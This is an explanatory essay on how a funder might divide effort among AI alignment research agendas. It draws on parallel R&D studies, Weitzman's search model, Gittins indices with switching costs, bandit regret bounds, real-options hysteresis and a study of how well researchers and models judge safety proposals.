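A stronger objection to diversification than the one about risk is that dividing people among several agendas could leave all of them unfinished. Working on a subject alone is hard, so the first few people who join may each add more than the person before. An alignment method also might not reduce any risk until it is mature. If so, the best plan might be to concentrate on the work best suited to the most likely route to advanced AI.

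In the running example, a minimum size could mean that no agenda produces anything until it has received 6 team-years. An even split of 10 team-years then achieves nothing, because each agenda gets only 5. Giving 6 to A and 4 to B is also worse than putting all 10 into one agenda, because the 4 spent on B are wasted. With 12 team-years, though, both agendas can reach the minimum, and the even split is well ahead again at 64.8%. A minimum size is therefore a reason to support fewer agendas and give each enough, but not necessarily to support only one.

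The size of the minimum varies with the work. A regulator can use the first good test of a dangerous capability even if researchers never write another. A mathematical proof missing one step may be worth very little until somebody supplies that step. Fully reverse engineering a network could be like the proof if the danger lies in the unexplained part, although partial explanations may still help with easier problems.

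Spreading effort also wins when one success isn't enough. Suppose agenda A would detect deceptive models and agenda B would correct them, and safety requires both. Putting everything on A gives no chance of success. Five team-years on each give 13.6%, and no other division does better. The favourite deserves no extra effort, because a shortage on either side limits the whole plan. Correlation helps here. If B can be sound only when A is, the agendas are more often sound together, and the chance that both succeed rises to 22.6%. A funder therefore needs to know whether two agendas are alternatives or parts of one solution before deciding whether their shared assumptions are a problem.

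### What weapons developers learned about parallel work

Economists at RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, studied a similar choice in the 1950s. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, concluded that the Air Force had the clearest reason to run competing projects when it wanted a large technical advance, it was very unsure which design would be best, and prototypes were cheap compared with the whole system.

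Nelson published a fuller version in 1961, with a numerical example that Scherer later examined in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (2011). The Air Force wants a new fighter plane. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. The test shows whether the design is easy or hard to finish. Each design has a 40% chance of being easy, in which case it needs another $50 million and 20 months. A hard one needs another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force finishes one design, choosing an easy one if it has found any.

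| Plan | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0M | 58.0 months |
| Two at once | $88.0M | 50.8 months |
| Three at once | $90.8M | 46.5 months |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4M | 65.7 months |

In Nelson's example, building two prototypes is faster and cheaper than building one. The second costs $10 million but raises the chance of finding an easy design from 40% to 64%, which saves an average of $12 million in later work. If each month of delay costs $1 million, building three prototypes at once is best.

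Scherer, who had worked on the same problem in the 1960s, points out that Nelson never considered trying designs one after another, which is the plan in the last row of the table. The Air Force builds a second prototype only if the first proves hard, and a third only if the second does too. This plan is the cheapest of the four but also the slowest. On these numbers, it beats building two or three prototypes at once only if a month's delay costs less than about $510,000. Scherer also objects to treating delay as a fixed charge, because the real loss is the benefit the finished project would have provided during those months. The more valuable the result, the stronger the case for working in parallel.

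In Scherer's own calculations, lower odds for each attempt also justify more attempts. Those attempts are all equally promising, so when the odds are low, a funder needs many of them. In the running example, a lower chance for B makes only the alternative less promising, so the favourite should get more of the money.

Scherer found that making every attempt at once was still wasteful. With a 1% chance of success per attempt, spreading the attempts over two periods was substantially more profitable, because an early success could make the later ones unnecessary. Using three or four periods added little. This benefit depends on being able to stop or change course. *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects* (1969) similarly distinguishes three uses of parallel work: providing better information, keeping options open and protecting against a bad outcome. Only the last matters if the choice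 is never revised.

The atomic bomb project is the best-known example of parallel work. US authorities at first supported five ways of producing the material for a bomb, each expected in May 1942 to cost about $100 million. According to Scherer, the methods' rankings changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941, gaseous diffusion and centrifuges looked best. Engineers could not get the centrifuges to work, and the government cancelled the centrifuge production plant in November 1942. Diffusion, combined with electromagnetic separation, produced the material for the Hiroshima bomb. Anyone who backed only one method in 1941 could easily have chosen the wrong one, but one famous success with a wartime budget doesn't show how often parallel work is worthwhile.

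The Air Force learned which kind of fighter design it had from a $10 million prototype, but a year of alignment research may reveal much less. In the running example, one team-year without a breakthrough lowers the chance that A is sound from 60% to only about 55%. Nelson's third condition, a cheap test, may therefore be missing just where the uncertainty is greatest. The other limitation is, again, correlation between agendas. Scherer warns that if one organisation launches all the attempts and favours certain broad approaches, the attempts will overlap and achieve less on average. A single dominant funder faces that problem even when it supports many teams.

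### Which option should come first?

Nelson's designs all looked equally promising at the start. In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, Weitzman (1979) solved a more general problem in which options differ in cost and in what they might be worth. A searcher faces several closed boxes, each with an unknown prize that is independent of the others. Opening a box costs money and reveals its prize. The searcher opens one box at a time and in the end keeps only the best prize found.

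Weitzman gave each box a reservation value, the size of a prize in hand that would make the searcher indifferent between stopping and opening that box. For a box that costs c to open and contains an unknown prize X, lecture notes titled *Optimal Search and One-Sided Search* (2015) give an equation equivalent to

c = β × E[max(X − z, 0)] − (1 − β) × z,

where z is the reservation value and E means the average over all possible prizes. β measures how much value a prize keeps if it arrives later. If delay doesn't matter, β is 1 and the equation says that the cost of opening the box equals the average improvement over z. The best strategy is to open the box with the highest reservation value first, and stop as soon as the best prize found is worth at least as much as the reservation value of every box still closed.

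*Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), a survey of work that followed Weitzman's, describes his example of a box that should be opened second even though it has a higher expected value, a lower cost, a higher minimum and less variation than the other box.

Suppose a safe pilot research project costs $1 million and produces a result worth either $10 million or $6 million, with equal probability. A long shot costs $2 million and has a 20% chance of producing a result worth $25 million, but otherwise produces nothing. Ignoring delay, the safe project has a reservation value of $8 million and the long shot has one of $15 million. Trying the long shot first earns $8.6 million on average after costs, compared with $8.4 million for trying the safe project first. The long shot is the better start because the funder can skip the safe project if it succeeds, whereas a funder who starts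 with the safe project will want to try the long shot whatever the result.

For an agenda that is worth V if it works and nothing if it doesn't, the formula without delay becomes z = V − c/p, where p is its chance of working. If two agendas have the same V and c, the one more likely to work should come first, so A comes before B. But an agenda that would work even if AI systems turned out to be deceptive and power-seeking might be worth much more than one that would help only in easier cases. It could then deserve the first try even if it is not the favourite.

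Weitzman's rule is harder to apply to research than to boxes, because a team may work for years without learning whether its agenda is sound. The searcher in Weitzman's model can also return to an earlier prize for free, whereas a funder that returns to an agenda it left may have to pay to rebuild the team.

### Can anyone pick the favourite?

These calculations all take the 60% and 50% as given, but in practice both figures are somebody's judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) suggests that experienced researchers often disagree about which work is promising. The study tested whether AI models could judge safety research proposals as well as people can, which first required measuring how well people agreed with one another.

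Baig and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, to generate 135 proposals from 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them judged the proposals for each question, first alone and then in pairs, where they discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The team then compared each person's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair.

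Before discussion, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, barely more often than chance. Discussion alone didn't raise agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement rose to 68% only for judgements where someone still felt strongly confident after discussion, and these were fewer than a fifth of the comparisons. For the final benchmark, the team kept 92 pairs in which one strongly confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They estimated that an experienced researcher would agree with the chosen answer in 77% of these unusually clear cases.

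Some of the disagreement was avoidable. In 17% of cases someone had misread the proposal, and in 9% someone didn't know about relevant earlier work. The most common cause, at 23%, was that people made different predictions, for example about how well a technique would carry over to new situations. In another 21%, people weighted importance, novelty and the chance of success differently. More careful reading would not settle these last two kinds of disagreement, which also divide supporters of rival agendas.

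The results may still exaggerate how hard it is to compare agendas. The proposals all came from one model, and the team had filtered them for quality, so many may have been similarly good. The time available was about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. One reader of *TASTE* objected on the forum LessWrong that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. A funder comparing agendas, by contrast, can study their past results for months. On the other hand, the results may understate the difficulty, because the benchmark measures agreement with other researchers, who could all be wrong, and because a short project is in some ways easier to judge than a programme meant for AI systems that don't exist yet.

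AI models did no better. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored highest, matching the chosen answers 60% of the time, and the rest were too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing. With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed at random would usually score between 40% and 60%. Swapping the order of two proposals could shift a model's stated probability by as much as 25 percentage points. Fable 5's score also varied with the amount of reasoning, from 60% at its highest effort setting to 48% at a low one.

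*IdeaTaste* (2026) tested whether models could propose promising research. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals based on papers available in 2025, and the study compared these with research published in 2026. Experts who didn't know which ideas came from models judged that the models' ideas trailed the researchers' ideas most in expected chance of success. Ideas that no human paper shared did worst. This is a small warning for funders who, like AE Studio, look for neglected approaches, although people who search for them deliberately may choose better than the models did.

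Poor judgement strengthens the case for spreading effort. With 10 team-years and independent agendas, even a funder who always identifies the better agenda does worse by concentrating on it. With 2 team-years, concentrating on A is better than an even split, but concentrating on B by mistake lowers the chance of success to 18%. The funder therefore has to choose correctly about 78% of the time to do better than an even split, which is roughly the rate Baig and colleagues estimated for experienced researchers on the clearest cases. If B can be sound only when A is, a funder with 10 team-years still has to identify A correctly about 75% of the time for concentration to be the better choice.

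These mistakes do fairly little harm because A and B are so close. Choosing the wrong one loses 3.6 percentage points with 2 team-years of effort and about 9 with 10 team-years. If one agenda were far better, a mistake would do more harm but would probably also be less likely. Baig and colleagues examined strongly confident judgements of proposals written for the same question. Agreement rose from 68% to 83% when they counted only pairs with a gap of at least two points, although fewer than 20 comparisons met that standard.

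## How far behind must an agenda fall before switching pays?

A funder that reviews its agendas every year can do better than one that fixes the whole plan in advance, because it can use each year's results to help decide where the next year's work should go. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler faces several machines with unknown payout rates and learns about a machine only by playing it. Playing the machine that looks best earns the most now, but trying another might reveal one that pays more.

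In the standard version, the gambler plays one machine at a time and can switch between them without penalty. Idle machines do not change. Each round of delay multiplies a payoff's value by β, which is a little below 1.

### One number for each agenda

Planning for every combination of results quickly becomes impossible. Ten agendas that can each be in ten conditions have ten billion combinations. Gittins and Jones showed in 1974 that none of this is necessary when switching is free. As Niño-Mora (2007), in *Two-Stage Index Computation for Bandits with Switching Penalties I*, recounts, they found a number that a funder can compute for each agenda separately, and proved that always working on the agenda with the highest number is optimal. That number is now known as the Gittins index:

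G = max over τ of E[R₀ + βR₁ + … + β^(τ−1) R_(τ−1)] / E[1 + β + … + β^(τ−1)].

R₀ is the reward in the first year of work, R₁ is the reward in the second, and E means the average over possible outcomes. The stopping time τ is a rule for quitting that uses only what the funder has seen so far, such as "stop at the first breakthrough or after three years". The index is therefore the highest average reward per year, with later years counting for less, that a funder who is free to quit at any point can expect from the agenda.

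The freedom to quit makes uncertain agendas more attractive than their average results suggest. Suppose a long shot produces no value in its first year, but that year reveals whether the idea works. It has a 30% chance of working, in which case it yields 1 unit of value in every later year. With β at 0.9, the best rule is to quit after a year if the idea fails and otherwise continue indefinitely. The expected discounted reward is 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 and the expected discounted time is 1 + 2.7 = 3.7, so the index is 2.7 / 3.7 = 0.73. The funder should therefore try the long shot before settling for an agenda that reliably yields 0.7 a year, even though the long shot will probably fail.

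To see why the index works, imagine that the funder must pay a fee for each year of work on an agenda. The Gittins index is the highest fee at which the agenda is still worth starting. Suppose the agenda's owner lowers the fee just enough to keep the funder from quitting after bad results. The funder can then at best break even, so its average rewards cannot exceed its average fees. An agenda's fees never rise, and they depend only on how its own work turns out. Because early payments count for more, the total is largest if the funder always works where the current fee is highest. A funder who does so also breaks even, because it never leaves an agenda while continuing would be profitable at the current fee. Its average rewards therefore equal the largest possible average total of fees, so no other plan can earn more on average.

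This proof, by Richard Weber, depends on switching between agendas being free, because the funder may have to switch every time one fee drops below another.

### The running example, year by year

In the running example, a sound agenda has a 20% chance of a breakthrough each year, so a year without one is evidence against the agenda. If the chance of soundness was p before a dry year, Bayes' rule gives

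0.8p / (1 − 0.2p)

afterwards.

| Dry years on the agenda | Chance that A is sound | Chance that B is sound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 54.5% | 44.4% |
| 2 | 49.0% | 39.0% |
| 3 | 43.4% | 33.9% |
| 4 | 38.1% | 29.1% |
| 5 | 33.0% | 24.7% |
| 6 | 28.2% | 20.8% |
| 7 | 23.9% | 17.3% |
| 8 | 20.1% | 14.4% |

Each year without a breakthrough makes an agenda look worse, so planning for a longer stretch only averages in worse years. If a breakthrough is worth 1, an agenda's index is therefore its chance of a breakthrough in the coming year, which starts at 12% for A and 10% for B. Unlike in the standard model, the first breakthrough on either agenda ends the search. The same order is still best, because the odds on each agenda only fall, so working each year on the agenda with the higher odds gives the best chance of success by every date.

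If switching is free, the team works on A for the first two years. That leaves A at 49.0%, just below B's 50%, so the team spends the third year on B. If that year is dry too, B drops to 44.4% and the team returns to A, then alternates every year. After ten dry years it has spent six on A and four on B, the same division that was best when the funder had to commit in advance.

No real team could work like that, so suppose each switch requires a year of preparation, during which the team learns the new subject and has no chance of a breakthrough. That year is twice the six months assumed earlier for a move from interpretability to scalable oversight. The team starts out fully trained on A. In the last column of the table below, a breakthrough in the first year is worth 1, and every year of delay takes 10% off its value.

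| Plan | Breakthrough within ten years | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Alternate yearly after two years on A, switching free | 60.7% | 0.49 |
| The same alternation, with a year of preparation per switch | 47.0% | 0.39 |
| Never leave A | 53.6% | 0.43 |
| Six years on A, eight on B, then back to A, with preparation | 57.9% | 0.47 |

After its first two years, the alternating team spends half its time preparing. It does worse than a team that never looks at B. Staying on each agenda for long stretches avoids most of the loss from preparation, so switching can still be worthwhile if the team does it rarely.

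### Why no single ranking always works

Banks and Sundaram (1994) proved in *Switching Costs and the Gittins Index* that no adjustment to the Gittins index can handle switching costs in general. Even if an agenda gets one number when the team is already working on it and another when it is idle, choosing the agenda with the highest number will sometimes be a mistake.

In a small example of this, starting work on any agenda costs 50 and β is 0.9. The team's current agenda yields 50 a year indefinitely, and a rival agenda yields 54. A quick project yields 125 in its first year and nothing afterwards.

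| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Stay on the current agenda | 500 |
| Quick project, then back to the current agenda | 480 |
| Move to the rival for good | 490 |
| Quick project, then the rival | 516 |

If only the quick project or only the rival is available, the team should stay where it is. If both are available, it should switch to the quick project at once and then move to the rival. After the quick project, the team loses 50 whether it returns to its original agenda or starts the rival, so it may as well choose the rival, which is slightly better.

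No single ranking can produce both answers, because the current agenda would have to rank above the quick project in the first case and below it once the rival is added, although neither has changed. A funder therefore cannot decide whether to leave an agenda just by comparing it with each alternative in turn, and also has to consider where the team would go next.

*Optimizing sequential decision-making under risk* (Malekipirbazari, 2025) extended the negative result to risk-averse decision-makers. It also proposed an approximate index for them that averaged close to 99% of the best possible result in simulations.

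### An index for staying and a lower one for switching

Asawa and Teneketzis proposed a practical compromise in 1996. The agenda a team is working on keeps its ordinary Gittins index, which they called the continuation index. Every other agenda gets a switching index, with the start-up cost c subtracted from its rewards:

S = max over τ of (E[R₀ + βR₁ + … + β^(τ−1) R_(τ−1)] − c) / E[1 + β + … + β^(τ−1)].

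The team switches agendas only when another agenda's switching index exceeds its current agenda's continuation index. Asawa and Teneketzis showed that these two indices partly describe the optimal plan, but Banks and Sundaram's result implies that they cannot describe it fully.

When switching takes time instead of money, the preparation counts as time spent on the new agenda and postpones its rewards. For a delay of ξ years, Niño-Mora (2007), in *Two-Stage Index Computation for Bandits with Switching Penalties II*, gives a formula equivalent, when there is no start-up fee, to

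S = max over τ of φF / ((1 − φ)/(1 − β) + φD),

where φ is the average of β^ξ, and F and D are the expected discounted reward and time once work begins.

In the running example, with a year of preparation and β at 0.9, the best plan for B is four years of work. That plan has an expected reward of 0.235, allowing for the delay, and an expected time of 3.72 years, including preparation. B's switching index is therefore 6.3%, well below the 10% it would have if the team were already working on B. A's index is 20% of its chance of being sound, so the team should stay with A until that chance falls below about 32%.

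| Preparation needed | B's switching index | A's chance must fall below | Dry years on A before leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 50% | 2 |
| Six months | 7.4% | 37% | 5 |
| One year | 6.3% | 32% | 6 |
| Two years | 4.9% | 25% | 7 |

The first six months of preparation time lower the threshold by 13 percentage points, while going from one year to two lowers it by only 7. A moderate preparation period is therefore enough to rule out frequent switching. The discount rate matters much less. If a year's delay takes 5% off the value of a breakthrough instead of 10%, the threshold with a one-year preparation period is still about 32%.

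The threshold also applies to switching back. With a year of preparation, the team leaves A after six dry years, when A is at 28.2% and B at 50%. Five dry years on B then bring B down to 24.7%, below A. But the team now has B's skills and would need another year to return to A, so it stays until eight dry years have reduced B to 14.4%. Economists use the term hysteresis for this gap between the point for leaving and the point for returning. When one agenda is at 28% and the other at 21%, the right choice depends on which one the team is already working on.

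A team that continues with A at 40% when B is at 50% does so because switching to B would take a year of preparation, during which it could instead make a breakthrough on A. From outside, this may look like the sunk cost fallacy.

Hysteresis also protects a funder from its own unreliable estimates. If a new panel of advisers could easily move the estimate for A from 49% to 53%, a funder that always backs the favourite might reverse its decision at every review. A funder with a switching threshold of 32% would ignore those changes.

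A budget may also list costs of leaving an agenda, such as severance pay or lost trust. Banks and Sundaram showed how to include these in the cost of arriving. With β at 0.9, a $750,000 charge for leaving an agenda has the same effect as paying $750,000 more on arrival and earning an extra $75,000 for every year on the agenda. The extra earnings raise the continuation index, so an expensive exit is a reason to stay on an agenda longer as well as to hesitate before starting it.

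### How good is the two-index rule?

In the running example it is nearly perfect. With a year of preparation, leaving A after seven dry years instead of six would be better by less than a tenth of a percent.

The rule does worse in the example with the quick project. That project's switching index is 75 and the current agenda's continuation index is 50, so a team following the rule switches even when it has no rival agenda to move to after the quick project. It gets 480 instead of 500, a loss of 4%. The switching index includes the cost of reaching the quick project but not the cost of starting something else when that project ends. In both examples the rule makes the team leave too early. A funder using it should be especially cautious about abandoning a lasting agenda for a short-lived opportunity.

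Niño-Mora tested the rule on randomly generated problems small enough for a computer to find the optimum. The main experiment used 100 pairs of projects. Each project had ten possible conditions, each with a random reward between 0 and 1, and moved among them at random while someone worked on it. Start-up costs ranged from 0 to 1, the highest possible reward in a single period, and β ranged from 0.2 to 0.9.

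On average, the two-index rule fell short of the optimum by less than 0.25%. The shortfall was largest when the cost of starting a project was about 0.3. It disappeared when that cost exceeded about 0.9, because switching was then so costly that both the rule and the optimal plan chose one project and stayed with it. The rule's average shortfall was always less than 40% of that of the plain Gittins index, which ignores switching costs. With three projects of eight conditions each, the rule's average shortfall remained below 0.3%.

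A later paper, *Fast Two-Stage Computation of an Index Policy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Niño-Mora, 2020), covered switches that take time, as in the running example. When every switch took the same time, the rule's average shortfall was at most 0.06%, and it was optimal for all but the shortest delays. The plain Gittins index fell short by more than fifty times as much.

These results are reassuring about typical cases, but the test projects were not much like research agendas. They moved randomly between good and bad conditions, so a project that had just done badly could soon do well, whereas an agenda in the running example only gets less promising until it succeeds. The averages can also hide individual cases as bad as the quick project. For a funder, the more useful finding is that the plain Gittins index, which ignores switching costs, did much worse. Even a rough allowance for those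 costs helps a lot, and making it exact adds little.

### When past results may mislead

So far we have assumed that the funder knows the odds, at least roughly. Computer scientists have also studied a much harsher version in which the funder doesn't know them at all. An adversary who knows the funder's method, but not its random choices, fixes every option's results in advance and may make an option look good until the funder switches to it.

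No method can guarantee a low total loss against such an adversary, so researchers measure regret instead. Regret is the funder's total loss minus the loss from staying with the single option that turned out best. If each switch costs λ, regret also includes λ times the number of switches. A method is learning if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, because its average regret per round then shrinks towards zero.

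When switching is free, the smallest regret that any method can guarantee over T rounds grows as the square root of T. Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013) proved in *Bandits with Switching Costs* that any fixed cost of switching raises this to roughly T^(2/3). To halve the average regret per round, the funder needs four times as many rounds when switching is free and eight times as many when it has a cost. Regret grows faster with switching costs because the funder has to switch in order to learn. If the funder could see every option's results without trying it, regret would grow as the square root of T even with switching costs.

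Working in blocks is a simple way to get close to the limit. *An Algorithm for Stochastic and Adversarial Bandits with Switching Costs* (Rouyer, Seldin and Cesa-Bianchi, 2021) presents a method that chooses an option at random for each block, favouring those with good records, and keeps it until the block ends. Blocks get longer over time. With two options, and a switching cost equal to the largest possible loss in one round, the first block lasts 2 rounds, the 50th lasts 8 and the 200th lasts 15.

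Gan (2026), in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, showed that a method can improve on this by more than a constant factor, which Rouyer and colleagues had believed impossible. The exact rate is (T / log T)^(2/3), slightly lower than T^(2/3), and a method that stays with one option throughout each block cannot achieve it. Gan's method makes up to four switches at random moments within a block and gives more weight to results from just before and after a switch. Conditions that affect both options equally have little time to change between those results, so the comparison is less noisy.

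The adversary is an extreme assumption. *Better Best of Both Worlds Bounds for Bandits with Switching Costs* (Amir, Azov and colleagues, 2022) showed that a method with the T^(2/3) worst-case guarantee can also limit regret to about log(T)/Δ², which grows far more slowly, when one option is better than the others by a constant amount Δ. If each option's results also come from a fixed distribution, a method designed for that case needs only about log T switches. Switching costs are so damaging in the worst case because past comparisons may not help the funder predict future results.

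The theory supports staying with one agenda for long stretches, but it doesn't determine how long those stretches should be for an alignment team. A funder who reviews its agendas annually makes perhaps 20 decisions. With two options and a switching cost equal to one round's maximum loss, Rouyer and colleagues' guarantee takes about 900 rounds to become as strong as the trivial guarantee from never switching.

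### Where research departs from the model

The standard model allows work on only one project at a time, but most funders can pay several teams. Two teams, each trained on a different agenda, could carry out the even split described earlier in five years. That split succeeds almost as often as the best plan with free switching, and nobody has to switch agendas. Funders who can afford two teams should therefore be slower to move people and quicker to start the second agenda alongside the first. New hires also need training, but hiring them does not interrupt the work on A.

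The model also assumes that projects do not deteriorate further the longer they sit idle. *Index policies for discounted bandit problems with availability constraints* describes ordinary switching costs as repair costs. An option breaks down as soon as the player leaves it, and the player pays to fix it on returning, with the same cost after one year as after ten. For a research team, the cost rises with time away, as in the earlier rebuilding example. This gives the team a reason to stay longer before leaving. If A could never be resumed, the best time to leave it would move from seven dry years to eight. The rising cost is also a reason not to return after a long absence.

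Idle agendas can improve as well. A method that failed on one generation of models may work on the next, or another funder's team may solve the problem that stopped progress. The funder then loses less by leaving, and should occasionally reassess the old agenda even if its own people haven't worked on it. Mathematicians call projects that can change while the decision-maker leaves them idle restless bandits. Finding the best plan for these is intractable in general, so practical methods again use approximate indices.

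Correlation between agendas can greatly change the threshold for switching. If B can be sound only when A is, every dry year on A counts against B too. B's chance of being sound stays at five-sixths of A's, so the team should not switch to B even if switching is free. Agenda C is sound exactly when A is not, so each dry year on A raises C's chance, from 40% at the start to 51.0% after two dry years, when A's is 49.0%. Before moving a team because its agenda has disappointed, a funder should check whether the same results also count against the new agenda.

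The model assumes that the funder knows how long switching takes. Uncertainty alone hardly changes the threshold for leaving A, which is still about 32% if preparation is equally likely to take six months or eighteen. A biased estimate does much more harm. A funder who expects six months of preparation will leave A after five dry years, but should wait seven if the move takes two years. Managers may easily count the months of retraining but forget the resignations, so they are more likely to switch too soon than too late.

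The 20% chance of a breakthrough is also an assumption. If a sound agenda succeeds in only 10% of years, a year without a breakthrough is weaker evidence against it. The probability that A is sound falls from 60% to only 57.4% after the first such year, and B overtakes A after four years instead of two. More patience is therefore justified in slow subjects, although researchers can shorten the wait if they find intermediate results that distinguish a sound agenda from an unsound one.

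Finally, new agendas can appear. Tsetlin, McCardle and Winkler, writing for the business school INSEAD, argue that the time to give up on an unresolved project depends mainly on how fast new projects arrive and how quickly they are usually completed. The faster new projects can be found, the less time a team should spend on an old one. Alignment researchers produce many new ideas, which is a reason to switch sooner, but only if a new idea is good enough to justify the preparation it requires. A fixed end date would be a reason to stay as it approaches, since a team that switches then may spend all its remaining time preparing.

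## What is it worth to keep a weaker agenda alive?

So far, a team has either worked on an agenda or left it. A funder can also pay a little each year so that an agenda it no longer favours can grow again quickly. Economists who study this kind of payment borrowed their methods from the stock market.

Suppose a share costs $100 today and in a year will be worth either $130 or $80, with equal probability. For a fee, an investor can buy an option, which is the right to buy the share for $100 in a year. If the price rises, the investor uses the option and gains $30 before the fee. If it falls, the investor lets the option lapse and loses only the fee. On average, the option earns $15 before the fee, while owning the share earns $5. If the two possible prices were $150 and $60, the share would be worth the same on average, but the option would earn $25. Uncertainty makes an option more valuable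 because the holder gains from higher prices but doesn't have to buy when the price falls.

A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to invest later in something such as a factory, a patent or a research team. Trigeorgis and Reuer (2017), in *Real Options Theory in Strategic Management*, warn against calling every future possibility an option. The holder must have a better claim on the opportunity than others do, for example through a contract or special knowledge. A funder that only keeps a list of interesting agendas therefore holds no option on them, because it would have to recruit and train people like anyone else.

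Four real options matter most for research agendas.

| Option | What the funder can do | What it costs to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | Start an agenda later, when more is known | The results of the years in between |
| Expand | Enlarge a small team if its early work goes well | The small team |
| Suspend and reactivate | Stop most of the work and resume it later | Upkeep in the meantime |
| Abandon | End the work and use the money elsewhere | Nothing until the funder uses it |

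The $52 million that Coefficient Giving will pay Resolution only if its hiring and computing needs justify it is an option to expand.

### Two thresholds instead of one

Firms often seem slow to react to changes in the market. Dixit (1992), in *Investment and Hysteresis*, observed that they wait to invest until prices are well above their long-run average costs, and then stay in business through long periods of losses. Dixit had published a model in 1989 that explains both habits. In it, a firm pays a running cost c while it operates and a lump sum k each time it starts. The price P that it earns moves up and down at random. An idle firm is worth

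V₀ = B × P^b,

which is the value of its option to start. An operating firm is worth

V₁ = P/r − c/r + A × P^(−a),

where r is the interest rate. The first two terms are the value of operating forever, and the last is the value of the option to stop. The firm starts when V₁ exceeds V₀ by k, and stops when the two are equal, assuming that stopping is free. At both thresholds the two curves must also have the same slope, since otherwise the firm could gain by moving the threshold slightly. These conditions determine the two thresholds and the constants A and B.

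In Dixit's main numerical example, the running cost is 1 a year, starting costs 4 and the interest rate is 2.5%. A firm that ignored uncertainty would start once the price covered its running cost plus interest on the starting cost, which is 1.1, and stop when the price fell below 1. If the price typically moves by about 10% a year, the firm should start only when the price reaches 1.47 and stop only when it falls to 0.77.

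The same equations apply to the team of five that costs $1.5 million a year and needs $750,000 of retraining before it can work on a new agenda. With an interest rate of 10%, they give these thresholds for the yearly value of the team's research:

| Typical yearly change in the value of the research | Start above | Stop below |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.58M | $1.50M |
| 20% | $2.0M | $1.2M |
| 40% | $2.3M | $1.1M |

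If the research is worth $1.6 million a year and its value typically changes by 20%, a funder should keep a team it already has but should not create one. One cause of this hysteresis was missing from the running example, where an agenda's prospects only get worse until it succeeds. In Dixit's model, a good year may follow a bad one, so a firm that stops may soon have to pay to start again. Greater uncertainty makes a reversal more likely and pushes the thresholds further apart.

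The dollar figures are only illustrative, because nobody can measure the yearly value of an alignment agenda this precisely. Part of the result can also reverse for research, as opposed to ordinary production. *'Reverse Hysteresis'* (Weeds, 1999) models a firm whose research produces a patent at an unpredictable time. The firm sells the patent at once, so an early discovery may force it to sell while the price is low. If starting costs are small and discoveries come quickly, the firm should suspend research and wait for a better price, even when it expects a profit. This argument has little force in alignment, because a safety method found early is still available when the need for it grows.

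### Uncertainty that only the work can resolve

The price in Dixit's model changes whether or not the firm operates, so the firm can learn about it by waiting. Much of the uncertainty in research can't be resolved that way. Pindyck (1992), in *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, separates technical uncertainty, which people can resolve only by doing the work, from uncertainty about outside conditions such as wages and regulations. The two kinds of uncertainty have opposite effects on when to begin.

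Pindyck illustrates technical uncertainty with a project whose first phase costs $1. That phase has a 50% chance of completing the project, and otherwise a second phase costing $4 is needed. The finished project is worth $2.80. An owner committed to finishing would spend $3 on average and so expect to lose $0.20. But an owner who can stop after the first phase would never spend the $4, because it exceeds the value of the finished project. With that option, the project is worth 0.5 × 2.80 − 1 = $0.40, so the owner should begin.

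In the second example, a project worth $3.20 costs $3 today. Next year it will cost $2 or $4, with equal probability. Investing now earns $0.20. Waiting a year and investing only if the cost falls earns an average of 0.5 × ($3.20 − $2) = $0.60, ignoring interest.

The uncertainty about whether an agenda is sound is mostly technical. A funder that waits for proof before paying for the first team may wait forever if nobody else does the work. How developers will build future AI systems is an outside uncertainty for most alignment teams, so a funder may do well to wait before committing dozens of people to a method that suits only one design. Many agendas involve both kinds of uncertainty, which favours starting early with a small team and delaying the expensive expansion.

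### Suspending an agenda instead of closing it

In Dixit's 1989 model, a firm that stops operating has to pay the full starting cost if it returns. In their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*, Dixit and the economist Robert Pindyck also let the firm suspend operations, pay for upkeep, and resume for less than it would cost to start from nothing.

In *Oversupply of Offshore Drilling Rigs and Optimal Strategy*, Martin and Brandão applied this model to drillships, which oil companies hire by the day. In their main case, a new ship costs $346.5 million and operating one costs $125,000 a day. An idle ship costs $15,000 a day to maintain and $60 million to return to work. The model gives four thresholds for the daily hire rate.

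| Decision | Daily rate |
|---|---|
| Buy a new ship | Above $384,000 |
| Reactivate an idle ship | Above $203,000 |
| Idle a working ship | Below $69,000 |
| Scrap an idle ship | Below $61,000 |

The average rate when they wrote, after adjusting for days without work, was about $114,000. At that rate, an owner should keep running a working ship at a small loss but leave an idle one idle.

Suspending the ship was worthwhile only within fairly narrow limits. Scrapping it would have been better if upkeep had exceeded about $7 million a year, rather than the assumed $5.5 million. Scrapping would also have been better if reactivation had cost more than about $85 million, or if hire rates had typically moved by less than about 30% a year. Upkeep can therefore be a waste even when restarting from nothing is very expensive, because the owner may never want to restart, or reactivation may cost almost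 as much as starting over.

Ship owners also choose how ready to keep an idle ship. They can keep some of the crew (warm stacking), which makes upkeep cost more and reactivation cost less, or lay off the whole crew (cold stacking). Of 52 idle drillships in December 2018, 34 were warm and 18 cold, so either the owners disagreed about which was better or their ships had different prospects. A skeleton research team is closer to warm stacking, with the added difficulty that researchers can resign.

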